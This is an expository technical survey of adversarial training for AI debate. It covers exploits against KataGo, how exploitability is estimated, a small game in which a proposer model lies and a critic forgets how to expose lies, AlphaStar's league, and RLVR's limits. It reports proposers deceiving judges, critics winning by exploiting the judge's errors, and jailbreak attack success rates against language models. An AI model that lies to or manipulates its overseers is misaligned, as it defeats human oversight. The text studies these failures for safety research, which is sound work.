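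Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. Finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much compute as the defence in their nine-round experiment. They suggest faster ways of generating attacks, or training methods such as AlphaStar's that keep a population of different players.

Their newest test used a KataGo network from May 2024, which still had the weakness, though it was harder to exploit. Their results don't show whether training since then has fixed it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) repeats the attack's original win rate of over 97%, but that figure applies to the 2022 network, which had not been trained against cyclic groups.

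### Exploitability and how to estimate it

What Wang and colleagues measured is a player's exploitability. Let u₁(π₁, π₂) be player 1's average payoff when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂. In a zero-sum game, player 2's payoff is the negative of this. The exploitability of a fixed player 2 is

$$\text{expl}(\pi_2)=\max_{\pi_1}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)-v_1,\qquad v_1=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2'}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2')$$

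The first term is player 1's average payoff from the best response to this player. The second, v₁, is player 1's average payoff at equilibrium. In matching pennies with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v₁ is 0. Suppose player 2 shows heads 60% of the time and player 1 wins when the coins match. Player 1's best response is always to show heads, which wins 60% of rounds and gives an average payoff of 0.2, so player 2's exploitability is 0.2.

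Go has too many positions to compute the best response to a player exactly. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) approximate it by freezing the player, training an opponent against it and measuring how much the opponent wins. If the KataGo attacker plays black and white equally often, the equilibrium payoff is 0 by symmetry. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the attacker's 97.3% win rate gives an average payoff of 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was therefore at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1.

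It is "at least" because the formula takes the maximum over all strategies, and a trained attacker is only one of them:

$$u_1(\hat\pi_1,\pi_2)-v_1\;\le\;\text{expl}(\pi_2)$$

The attacker also learns by trial and error, so it can miss the winning strategy for the same reasons self-play did. In the matching-pennies example, an attacker that settled on showing heads and tails equally often would earn 0 on average, making player 2 appear to have no weakness.

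Timbers and colleagues compared their estimates with exact values in games where those are available. In one variant of poker, a player who acts at random has an exact score of 8,800 on their scale, which adds the two sides' best-response winnings. Their trained attacker reached 7,960, and an older method that relies on hand-written poker rules reached 5,690. In several small games with stronger opponents, the trained attacker reached between 95% and almost 100% of the exact value.

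In Go there is no exact value to check the estimates against. Timbers and colleagues tested two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, and their attacker won about 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. They then trained an attacker in stages, first against AlphaZero with almost no search and then with more, up to the full 800 simulations per move. They report a new win rate of around 90%, while Wang and colleagues, discussing the same results, give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at full search. By either account, training the attacker in stages exposed far more weakness than the first test had.

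In the first test, the version that the attacker beat less often, in 20% of games, was the weaker Go player and won only 23% of its games against the other version. A developer who picked the winner of matches between them would have chosen the version that the attacker beat more often. But the attacker's win rates are lower bounds, so a better attacker might have beaten the weaker player more often than the stronger one.

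In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did relatively badly against the KataGo versions they had trained to beat, which made those versions look more robust than the rest. The ninth attacker then beat all of them, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker attackers had got stuck in training and that the versions they faced were no more robust than the final one. A low win rate therefore means little without a record of how thoroughly the attacker was trained. The original ring attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits after training with 4.7% of the compute used to train KataGo, and 94% with 7.6%.

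Different search methods can miss different things. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, which doesn't train an attacker but searches for situations in which a fixed player does badly. Its search algorithm aims for variety as well as strength. Several such searches would give a better lower bound than one, but still only a lower bound.

### The same test for a debater

In debate, a developer could freeze the proposer and the judge, train a new critic against them, and compare its win rate with that of the critic from the original training run. Buhl and colleagues include a check of this kind in their safety case. The old critic provides a baseline, which Go doesn't need because symmetry fixes the equilibrium result. In debate, no one knows how often a critic should win, since that depends on how many of the proposer's answers are false and how often the judge errs. If the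 original proposer and critic were at equilibrium, the new critic could not do better than the old one, so a reliably higher win rate proves that they were not.

The gain doesn't show why the critic wins, however. Let f be the share of the proposer's answers that are false, and let ΔW be the rise in the critic's win rate on each kind of answer:

$$\text{gain}=f\,\Delta W_{\text{false}}+(1-f)\,\Delta W_{\text{true}}$$

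Suppose 10% of the answers are false. The old critic wins 20% of debates about false answers and, because the judge sometimes errs, 5% of debates about true ones. The new critic wins 60% of debates about false answers and 15% of debates about true ones. Its overall win rate is 13 percentage points higher, with 4 points coming from false answers and 9 from true ones. Most of the measured weakness is therefore judge hacking (winning by exploiting the judge's errors), and even some of the 4 points may come from bad arguments against answers that happened to be false.

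The total can also hide a large gain on false answers. If only 1% of answers are false and the new critic goes from refuting none of them to refuting all of them, the total gain is one percentage point. A judge who rejects a sound refutation can hide a gain entirely. The estimate is still a lower bound for the whole game, judge included, but it can be too high or too low as a measure of the refutations that training missed. A developer would have to report true and false answers separately, which is possible on test questions with known answers but not on the questions that debate is meant for.

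In Go, the rules determine who won, so every win by the attacker exposes a real weakness in KataGo. This includes wins by the passing trick, which looks like a technicality because human players would normally agree that the attacker's stranded stones were dead before counting the score. KataGo had trained under the rules that Wang and colleagues used, so it lost by the standard it was supposed to meet. In debate, the judge's verdict is only a proxy for the truth, so a critic that wins on a technicality has found a weakness in the judge.

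Go also limits each turn to a few hundred legal moves, whereas a critic can write anything. The Go attacker could look ahead by running KataGo's network on each possible position. A critic could similarly sample the proposer's replies to several objections before choosing which objection to make, but it could only test objections that it thinks of. It would probably also need a curriculum, perhaps starting with earlier and weaker versions of the proposer.

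The critic's starting weights may matter more. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker random weights partly to encourage exploration. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the ring attacker that had not yet learned to use the ring, whereas attackers that started from the finished version kept finding new rings. No one can train a language-model critic from random weights on verdicts alone, so it would have to start from the base model, the language model before debate training. If the proposer and the first critic started from the same model, the new critic would share whatever tendencies kept the first one from finding the refutation. A base model from another developer would be a more independent test. Playing saved versions of the debaters against each other takes less compute, but it tests only strategies that training has already produced.

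A developer could also freeze the critic and train the proposer, which would look for lies that the critic misses. Part of the gain would then come from false answers that the judge accepts because the critic says nothing useful, as in the pull-request example.

Language models have faced similar tests in a different game, where an attacker tries to get a defending model to produce harmful output. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports how often four attack methods succeeded against the same defending model. Two methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, and an attacker trained in the game succeeded 11.3% of the time. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for text that may look like gibberish, succeeded 25.3% of the time. The choice of attacker also changed which defence looked better. Against the first method, a rival defence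 called Self-RedTeam failed 37.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the original model, but against GCG it failed slightly less often, at 23.4%.

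## Forgetting and cycling: a small lying game and AlphaStar's league

A critic can find a refutation, earn reward for it and later stop using it. This can happen even in a game small enough to follow update by update, where each debater has only two options.

### A game of lying and checking

The proposer either gives the honest answer or lies. The critic has only a few words and must decide how to spend them before it can tell which kind of answer it faces. It can check the answer, which exposes a lie, or make a generic attack that would fit any answer, such as a complaint about missing evidence. The proposer's chances of winning are:

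| | Critic makes a generic attack | Critic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer is honest | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Proposer lies | 0.8 | 0 |

A check always defeats a lie. Against a true answer, though, it wastes the critic's words, so an honest proposer does slightly better against a check than against a generic attack. Lies do well against generic attacks because a liar can pick whichever answer sounds most convincing.

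Let x be the probability that the proposer lies and y the probability that the critic checks. An honest answer wins with probability 0.5 + 0.1y and a lie with probability 0.8 − 0.8y. The proposer has no reason to change x only if these are equal. From the critic's side, the proposer wins with probability 0.5 + 0.3x against a generic attack and 0.6 − 0.6x against a check, and the critic has no reason to change y only if those are equal:

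$$0.5+0.1y=0.8-0.8y\;\Rightarrow\;y=\tfrac13,\qquad 0.5+0.3x=0.6-0.6x\;\Rightarrow\;x=\tfrac19$$

At the game's only equilibrium, the proposer lies one time in nine, the critic checks one time in three, and the proposer wins 53.3% of debates. A false answer wins about 6% of debates. The game falls short of the hope that both debaters tell the truth at every equilibrium, because checking lowers the critic's payoff whenever the answer is true.

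Now let both debaters learn. As in the one-logit model, one number sets how often each debater takes an option: a for lying and b for checking. Both use the natural policy gradient, which changes a logit in proportion to the extra reward that the option earns. With a learning rate of 1, each update is

$$a\leftarrow a+(0.3-0.9y),\qquad b\leftarrow b+(0.9x-0.1)$$

Here 0.3 − 0.9y is the lie's win rate minus the honest answer's, and 0.9x − 0.1 is what the critic gains by checking. Lying increases when the critic checks less than a third of the time, and checking increases when the proposer lies more than a ninth of the time. Each debater's rule depends only on the other's behaviour, so nothing pulls a debater towards its own equilibrium rate.

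Suppose both start at 50%. Lies win 40% of debates and honest answers 55%, so a falls by 0.15. Checking gains the critic 0.35, so b rises by that much. After one update, the proposer lies 46% of the time and the critic checks 59% of the time. Repeating the calculation gives these turning points:

| Update | Lie rate | Check rate | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | lying falls, checking rises |
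| 7 | 10% | 80% | both fall |
| 31 | 0.03% | 32% | lying rises, checking falls |
| 63 | 12% | 3% | both rise |
| 75 | 68% | 34% | lying falls, checking rises |

From update 13 to update 53, the proposer lies in fewer than 1% of debates. The critic's check rate drops from 74% to 5% over the same period, because almost every answer it checks is true and checking a true answer loses reward. Its win rate rises from 43% to 49%, so a developer watching the win rate would think the critic was improving while it was forgetting how to expose a lie. The proposer then lies more often again, and by update 71 it lies in 53% of debates while the critic checks in 8%.

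The debaters never settle. After 75 updates they are back near where they began, but farther from equilibrium, and the next lap is wider still. With smaller steps the widening slows, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the path closes into a loop. The lie rate then swings between 0.1% and 53%, and the check rate between 5% and 76%. The path closes because the following quantity never changes along it:

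$$G=-\tfrac19\ln x-\tfrac89\ln(1-x)-\tfrac13\ln y-\tfrac23\ln(1-y)$$

Differentiating G gives 0.9(x − 1/9)(1/3 − y) from the proposer's learning and 0.9(x − 1/9)(y − 1/3) from the critic's. These add to zero, so G stays constant. G is smallest at the equilibrium, so debaters that start elsewhere can't reach it. With the ordinary policy gradient, each logit changes more slowly when its option is very rare or very common, but the path is still a closed loop. If both debaters start at 50%, the lie rate under this gradient swings between 3% and 54%.

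### Average play and final play

Over the first 76 updates, the average lie rate is 10.9% and the average check rate is 32.2%, close to the equilibrium values of 11.1% and 33.3%. The total change in a is the sum of the terms 0.3 − 0.9y, so if a ends near where it started, the check rate y must have averaged about a third. The model from a single update can still be far from these averages. The proposer almost never lies at update 31, but lies more than half the time at update 71.

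The same thing happens in a wide class of games and learning rules. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies learners that at each moment play the strategy that would have earned the most so far, minus a penalty that usually discourages concentrating on a few options. Different penalties give different familiar rules, including the one in the lying game. The paper proves that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium where both players use all their options, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different penalties.

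Their proof first shows that learning preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences between options, which in the lying game are the two logits. A cloud of starting points therefore can't shrink towards an equilibrium. They then find a constant like G that keeps the paths bounded, and bounded paths in a volume-preserving flow must keep coming back close to where they started. These are still no-regret learners, whose average shortfall against their best fixed strategy shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so a no-regret guarantee doesn't imply that the players settle down.

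Some changes to the learning rule stop the circling. An optimistic learner adds twice the newest gradient and subtracts the previous one, so it reacts partly to where its opponent is heading. Near the equilibrium of the lying game, the plain update widens the circle by about half on each lap, while the optimistic update shrinks it by about a third. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves this more generally for bilinear games, where each player's payoff is linear in its own choice when the other's is fixed. In the simplest such game, ordinary gradient descent diverges whenever both players start at nonzero values, while the optimistic version converges. The paper was motivated by generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator learns by trying to fool a second network.

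According to *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020), later work extended the result to players who choose probabilities, which covers the lying game. A related method, which computes an extra gradient before each step, converges for a class of games that includes convex-concave ones, where every local optimum of a player's problem is also a global one. A neural-network debater's win rate is not known to have this property as a function of its weights, so these proofs don't apply to such debaters.

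They also assume that players see exact gradients, whereas a debater gets only bandit feedback, meaning the payoff of the action it took. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports the best possible rates in that case. Over t rounds, the average strategy's distance from equilibrium can shrink like t^(−1/2), but the final strategy's can shrink only like t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.01 of equilibrium takes 10,000 rounds for the average strategy, a million for the final strategy in expectation, and 100 million for the final strategy with high probability. *The Harder Path* (2026), which also studies this gap, describes the game as one in which each player takes a single action without seeing the other's. Debaters read each other's statements, which should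 make learning easier, but they also have far more than a short list of actions.

Self-play has worked better in practice than the theory suggests. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single learner with a regularised policy gradient reached superhuman play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. A superhuman player can still have an exploitable weakness, as KataGo did.

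### A critic that can respond to the lie

The lying game makes the critic choose blind. In a proposer–critic debate, the critic normally reads the answer first. Suppose it can tell a false answer from a true one, and keep the same four win rates. Its best play is then to make a generic attack on true answers and check false ones. An honest proposer wins half its debates, and a lie wins with probability 0.8(1 − y), where y is now the check rate on false answers only. Lying doesn't pay as long as

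$$0.8(1-y)\le 0.5\;\Rightarrow\;y\ge\tfrac38$$

Honesty is now an equilibrium, which is good for debate. But there is a range of such equilibria, since an honest proposer can be paired with a critic that would check anywhere from 38% to 100% of false answers. The critic earns the same reward in every case because it never sees a false answer. The refutation is off-path, meaning that the threat of it keeps the proposer honest even though the critic never has to make it.

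The lie's logit now changes by 0.3 − 0.8y per update, and the logit for checking false answers by 0.8x. Once the proposer stops lying, the critic no longer gets any reward for refuting lies, so the more honest the proposer is at the start, the less the critic learns about exposing them. With small steps and exact gradients, if both x and y start at 50%, the proposer becomes honest and the critic's check rate settles at 88%. If the proposer starts out lying only 10% of the time, the check rate settles at 63%, and if it starts at 1%, at 52%.

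Mertikopoulos and colleagues also cover games like this one, where no equilibrium uses every option. They prove that play approaches the set of options that equilibria do use. In this game, that means the proposer becomes honest, but the result doesn't determine how often the critic checks false answers. Their idealised learners stop changing once they reach that set. A real critic keeps training on true answers, which can change its response to false ones because the same weights produce both.

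Suppose the critic starts by checking 99% of all answers, true or false. Checking true answers lowers its reward, so training cuts its check rate on them to 1%, which divides the odds of a check by about 9,800. If half of that change in the logit carries over to false answers, the critic's check rate on them falls to 50%, and lying still earns less reward than telling the truth. If 60% carries over, the rate falls to about 29%, which is below the threshold. If all of it carries over, the critic can't treat the two kinds of answer differently, and the game reduces to the original one. Random drift could also push the check rate on false answers below the threshold, but more slowly. If unrelated training moved the logit by 0.05 in a random direction at each update, falling from 99% to the threshold would typically take about 10,000 updates.

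Once the check rate is below 3/8, lying again gives the proposer a higher expected reward than honesty. If the check rate has drifted to 20% while the proposer still lies 1% of the time, lying climbs to about 9% of answers before the critic learns enough to reverse the rise, and the check rate settles at 59%. If the critic has almost completely forgotten and checks only 1% of false answers, lying reaches 66% before it falls. The check rate then recovers to 94%, and the drift can begin again.

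A proposer that almost never lies may take a long time to discover that lying now earns more reward. If it lies once in 10,000 answers, 160 samples contain no lie 98% of the time. Exploration failure, which elsewhere keeps lies from being exposed, would here help keep the proposer honest. But this protection is weak, because training on another kind of question could make lies more common after the critic has forgotten how to answer them.

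Game theorists have a stricter notion of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, which requires a best reply to every possible move, including moves the opponent never makes. *MAGIC* (2026) applies it to a game in which one language model writes attack prompts and another must respond safely, and proves that a defender that converges to such an equilibrium responds safely to any prompt. In the lying game, only a critic that checks every false answer meets this standard. The proof assumes that the defender reaches the equilibrium, but in the lying game, rewards from debates that the proposer opens honestly can't push the critic towards it.

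Irving and colleagues feared this instability, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies and lying returns. Their point about debaters manipulating the judge also applies here. A system may be safe because its debaters stay honest throughout training, or because debate would correct a sudden large defection. They think a system that is safe only in the first way is probably not stable under large disturbances. An honest proposer facing a critic that checks 40% of false answers would be safe only in the first way.

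### Games with no best player

Forgetting can continue indefinitely because a debater may get better against its latest opponent while getting worse against older ones. Suppose three debaters each play both sides of the original lying game. The Checker is honest and checks, the Bluffer is honest but only makes generic attacks, and the Liar lies and makes generic attacks. Averaged over both sides, the Bluffer beats the Checker 55% of the time, the Liar beats the Bluffer 65%, and the Checker beats the Liar 75%. The Bluffer beats the Checker because the Checker wastes words checking true answers. A learner that always moves to whatever beats its latest opponent goes from Checker to Bluffer to Liar and back to Checker.

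Balduzzi and colleagues, in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), prove that any game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a rating, and the difference in ratings gives the result. The cyclic part is whatever is left over, and it averages out to nothing. For the three debaters, measured as win rate above 50%, the sum is:

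| Match | Result | From ratings | From the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker against Liar | +25 | +10 | +15 |
| Liar against Bluffer | +15 | 0 | +15 |
| Bluffer against Checker | +5 | −10 | +15 |

The Checker is rated 10 points above each of the other two debaters, but the cycle is strong enough that it still loses to one of them. If the game were purely transitive, a player that beat the latest version would also beat every earlier one, and self-play would be the natural way to train. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that games with a cyclic part need other algorithms because they may have no single best player. They use the equilibrium mixture of players in place of a best player. For the three debaters, that mixture is one third Checkers, one ninth Liars and the rest Bluffers, which reproduces the equilibrium rates of the original game.

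They also change the aim of training from finding one best agent to enlarging what they call the gamescape, a geometric picture of all the ways a population's players can do against one another. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) gives a practical reason for keeping such a population. When strategies beat each other in cycles, results against one type of opponent can't establish whether a player is strong. The Bluffer, for example, looks good when tested only against Checkers.

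### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind faced this problem in 2019 when it trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a real-time video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. Some kinds of army beat others in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *AlphaStar* (2019), the project's announcement, describes forgetting as the most salient weakness of self-play, since an agent may keep improving yet lose the ability to beat an earlier version of itself. Some army types are also easier to improve than others. An agent that concentrates on these stops practising the rest, which then look worse than they are.

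A standard remedy is fictitious self-play, which trains against all earlier versions of the agent in equal shares. DeepMind found it insufficient. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that the agent wastes many games on old versions it already beats almost every time. They instead draw an opponent B for agent A with a probability that depends on how often A beats it:

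$$P(B)=\frac{f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }C])},\qquad f_{\text{hard}}(w)=(1-w)^p,\quad f_{\text{var}}(w)=w(1-w)$$

The function f_hard favours opponents that A usually loses to. With p = 2, an opponent that A beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. The function f_var favours opponents of about A's own level, which gives a struggling agent some wins to learn from. Prioritising matters because a counter-strategy may be strong but rare. In a pool of 900 players, equal sampling would give a single opponent with that strategy about one game in 900, and losing that game would barely change the agent's average result.

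Vinyals and colleagues put these opponents into a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents are meant to play well against everyone. They spend 35% of their games on current main agents, 50% on prioritised opponents from the league's whole history, and 15% on old main agents they can no longer beat and on past main exploiters. Main exploiters train against the main agents and look only for their weaknesses. League exploiters look for strategies that no one in the league can beat. When an exploiter wins over 70% of its games, or runs out of time, a frozen copy joins the league. Main exploiters then return to the weights they had after imitating human games, and league exploiters do so a quarter of the time.

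The league trained three main agents and nine exploiters, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days. Three-quarters of the compute went to the exploiters, whose job was to be good opponents. The league accumulated almost 900 players, and the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

Tests in a simplified setting, with one map and one of the game's three factions, measure strength and forgetting separately. Elo is a rating scale from chess. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

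| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current, half favouring hard past ones | 1,540 | 71% |

Ordinary self-play comes within 21 points of the best rating, but in its worst matchup it loses to a former version of itself more often than it wins. The mixture keeps the fast learning of self-play and avoids most of the forgetting. In debate, a critic's overall win rate resembles the rating, and a developer would have to test the critic on old lies to measure the forgetting shown in the last column.

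Exploiters also helped. When Vinyals and colleagues added main exploiters, the main agents' Elo rose from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. To estimate exploitability, they also let each league choose its best mixture of players against the others. With the same additions, the league's score on this measure rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. Some of the test opponents came from a full league, so the comparison may favour league training. The matches against people can't settle how exploitable AlphaStar was either, since opponents didn't know whom they were playing and couldn't practise against its habits. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player, said after the project that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

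### What a league of past lies would need

The simplest equivalent in debate is to train the critic partly on old false answers. In the original lying game, the critic gains from checking only when more than a ninth of the answers it sees are false. If stored lies make up 5% of its debates, the current proposer can still lie sometimes without making checking worthwhile, and the lying rate at the centre of the cycle falls from 11% to about 6%. If they make up 15%, checking is always worthwhile, so the critic ends up checking everything, and a proposer that trains against it stops lying. The drawback is that the critic wastes words checking every true answer, so honest proposers win 60% of debates.

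A critic that can tell false answers from true ones needs fewer stored lies. At 5%, they add 0.04 per update to its logit for checking, even when the current proposer never lies. That would raise a check rate of 20% to 90% in about 90 updates. Stored lies also change the critic little once it has learned to check, because a critic that wins all eight debates in a group gets no update. This happens with 94% of groups at a check rate of 99%, but with only 51% at a check rate of 90%, so the critic gets more updates as it forgets to check.

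Choosing which lies to train against is harder than choosing opponents in StarCraft. AlphaStar's rule favours opponents that keep winning, and the fixed rules of the game mean those wins are earned. In debate, a proposer may keep winning because its answer is true or because it has fooled the judge. A league that favoured undefeated proposers could fill up with correct answers and train the critic to argue against them. Using questions with known answers would avoid this, but debate is meant for questions whose answers are unknown. It would be safer to copy AlphaStar's category of forgotten opponents by keeping an archive of answers that an earlier critic refuted but the current one does not. This relies on the judge's earlier verdicts to identify lies, so any mistakes in those verdicts would carry over into the archive.

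The developer would also have to decide whether to store answers or whole proposer models. A stored answer takes little space but can't be defended in later turns. A stored proposer can defend its lie and adapt it to the critic's objections, but this requires running a second large model. Either way, the pool needs many different lies. KataGo's defence against one ring attack worked poorly against the next, and a critic could similarly memorise the lies in the pool.

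There is still little evidence from language models. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) uses a fixed past opponent, though in a different kind of self-play, where a model learns to prefer real responses to ones it generated itself. As the model's responses come to resemble the real ones, the signal from the current opponent fades. The method therefore also compares the model's responses with those from the initial model, which never change, so part of the signal remains. The reacting critic would similarly need a source of reward for refutation that remains when the current proposer is honest. By contrast, Self-RedTeam, introduced in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), generates both the attacks and the responses in each batch from the current model.

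Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested a growing history more directly. A language model wrote and revised small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer in the game Core War. When it optimised programs against a single opponent, the specialists together beat or tied 283 of 294 programs written by people, but each one beat only about 28%. In the full method, each new program had to defeat all its predecessors at once, and the programs became more general from round to round. Separate runs also came to behave alike. Kumar and colleagues point out that each newcomer matters less as the history grows. In debate, a new lie added to a pool of 99 others would similarly make up only 1% of it, unless the developer gave it priority. The experiment did not test whether a judge could be fooled, because the simulator decided who won.

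Training against past versions of an agent doesn't always help. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents learning a card game did slightly worse when they trained against saved versions of themselves than against the current version. The paper attributes this to agents using part of their limited training on mistakes they could already punish, and says longer training might reverse the result. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model against different opponents in six games. Training against itself worked better than training against a random player or search programs of several strengths. The base model won 57% of its games against the random player and only 5% against the strongest program, and both mismatches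 gave it less varied moves to learn from. They didn't report a comparison with a pool of past versions. For a debate league, the result favours training on lies that the critic refutes about half the time.

Developers still build pools of opponents when robustness matters more than speed. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew each opponent from the agent's past versions with 75% probability. It favoured recent versions but kept the early ones so that the agent would not forget how to respond to poor play. The remaining opponents came from 20 fixed drivers, some of which had trained without any rivals. These drivers put the agent in situations that its past versions would not have created, because those versions all drove in similar ways.

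A league of this kind preserves refutations that some critic has already found, and its exploiters search for new ones, but that search depends on where they start. AlphaStar's exploiters started from imitation of human games, and DeepMind thought that even a diverse league would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies without such prior knowledge. In the simplified tests, an agent without human data reached an Elo of 149, while an agent that only imitated people, with no reinforcement learning, reached 936. The exploiters in a debate league would start from the base model and the arguments it already tends to write.

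## Can reinforcement learning reach arguments the base model never writes?

A debate league that starts from the base model can find a new refutation only if reinforcement learning can take the model beyond what it already tends to write. Most of the evidence on this comes from mathematics and programming, where a checking program rewards each answer with 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that RLVR makes a model better at producing solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. Others have since disputed this, partly with new experiments and partly by defining "new" differently.

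### Pass@k and the crossing curves

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it can solve a problem at all, because it may fail once and succeed on the fiftieth attempt. Yue and colleagues therefore measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a model's score on a test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a critic, pass@k would be the chance that at least one of k critiques of the same answer contains the refutation.

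Pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 60% on eight of them and cuts it to zero on the other two, so average accuracy rises from 5% to 48%. With 32 attempts per problem, the base model's pass@k is 81% and the trained model's is 80%. With 100 attempts, the base model reaches 99% and the trained model stays at 80%.

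Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and mathematics problems with images. Their mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a LLaMA model with 8 billion, and gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models led at k = 1, and the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, drawing eight answers per problem, and tested it on those problems and on 821 similar ones it had not seen:

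| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by three points. The early losses are small enough that the choice of algorithm matters. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and one ended about half a point above the base model on both sets.

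They also compared which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. On a set of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved. A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so they read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved on an easier test, 24 had at least one sound solution. In contrast, a model trained by distillation, meaning on solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base model at every k.

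### What "beyond the base model" can mean

A language model gives every possible next word some probability, so it could in principle write any text. Yue and colleagues note that with astronomically many attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. But a test's sampling settings can rule some texts out. In their tests, they sampled at temperature 0.6, which makes likely words more likely, and kept only the most likely words that together held 95% of the probability. If a model gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%, the temperature cuts the 10% to 2.5%, and the cut-off then removes that word. Their training runs sampled at temperature 1.0, where the word would have kept its 10% chance. Training can therefore try texts that the base model could never produce in the test.

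More often, "beyond the base model" means that the base model failed in every attempt the researchers made. This evidence is stronger when they made more attempts. The table gives the highest success rate at which there would still be a one-in-20 chance that every attempt fails.

| Attempts, all failures | Success rate the model could still have |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
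| 1,024 | 0.3% |

A critic that failed to write the refutation in 256 attempts might still write it 1.2% of the time. In that case, 9% of groups of eight critiques would contain it, and ordinary training could reinforce it.

An output can also be new only because it combines steps the model already knows. A critic may know how to ask which version of a library the documentation covers, and how to look up the version in production, but never do one after the other. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, mostly counts such a gain as changed behaviour. He treats a solved problem as possible new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong, and he then looks for the deciding step in the base model's other answers. This is a sensible way to test what a model knows, but a debate depends on what the critic writes. A critic that learned to do both steps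 in sequence would start to win debates it used to lose.

### Longer training, and training on failures

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually overtake the base model. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that it does. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's strongest evidence came from puzzles about letters drawn on a grid, on which the base model did badly. Later tests have been less favourable. ProRL's model did poorly on *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a set of mathematics problems that small open models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each, when given the same number of attempts.

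Yang compared 20 released models, including a later version, ProRL v2, with the models they started from, all of which already wrote long chains of reasoning. He split each gain in accuracy into finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the other model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part, net of the problems that only the base model solved, never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. He also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just five held up. He gave the base model 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these problems, and it solved 87.

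ProRL v2, which had trained for 3,000 steps, accounts for two of the five. However, its overall gain in physics at its own length limit came entirely from finishing within that limit. Across the 16 models with a stated number of steps, longer training hardly predicted more new solutions. Yang works alone and language models did most of the reading, but giving the base model extra attempts was enough to rule out most of the apparent discoveries.

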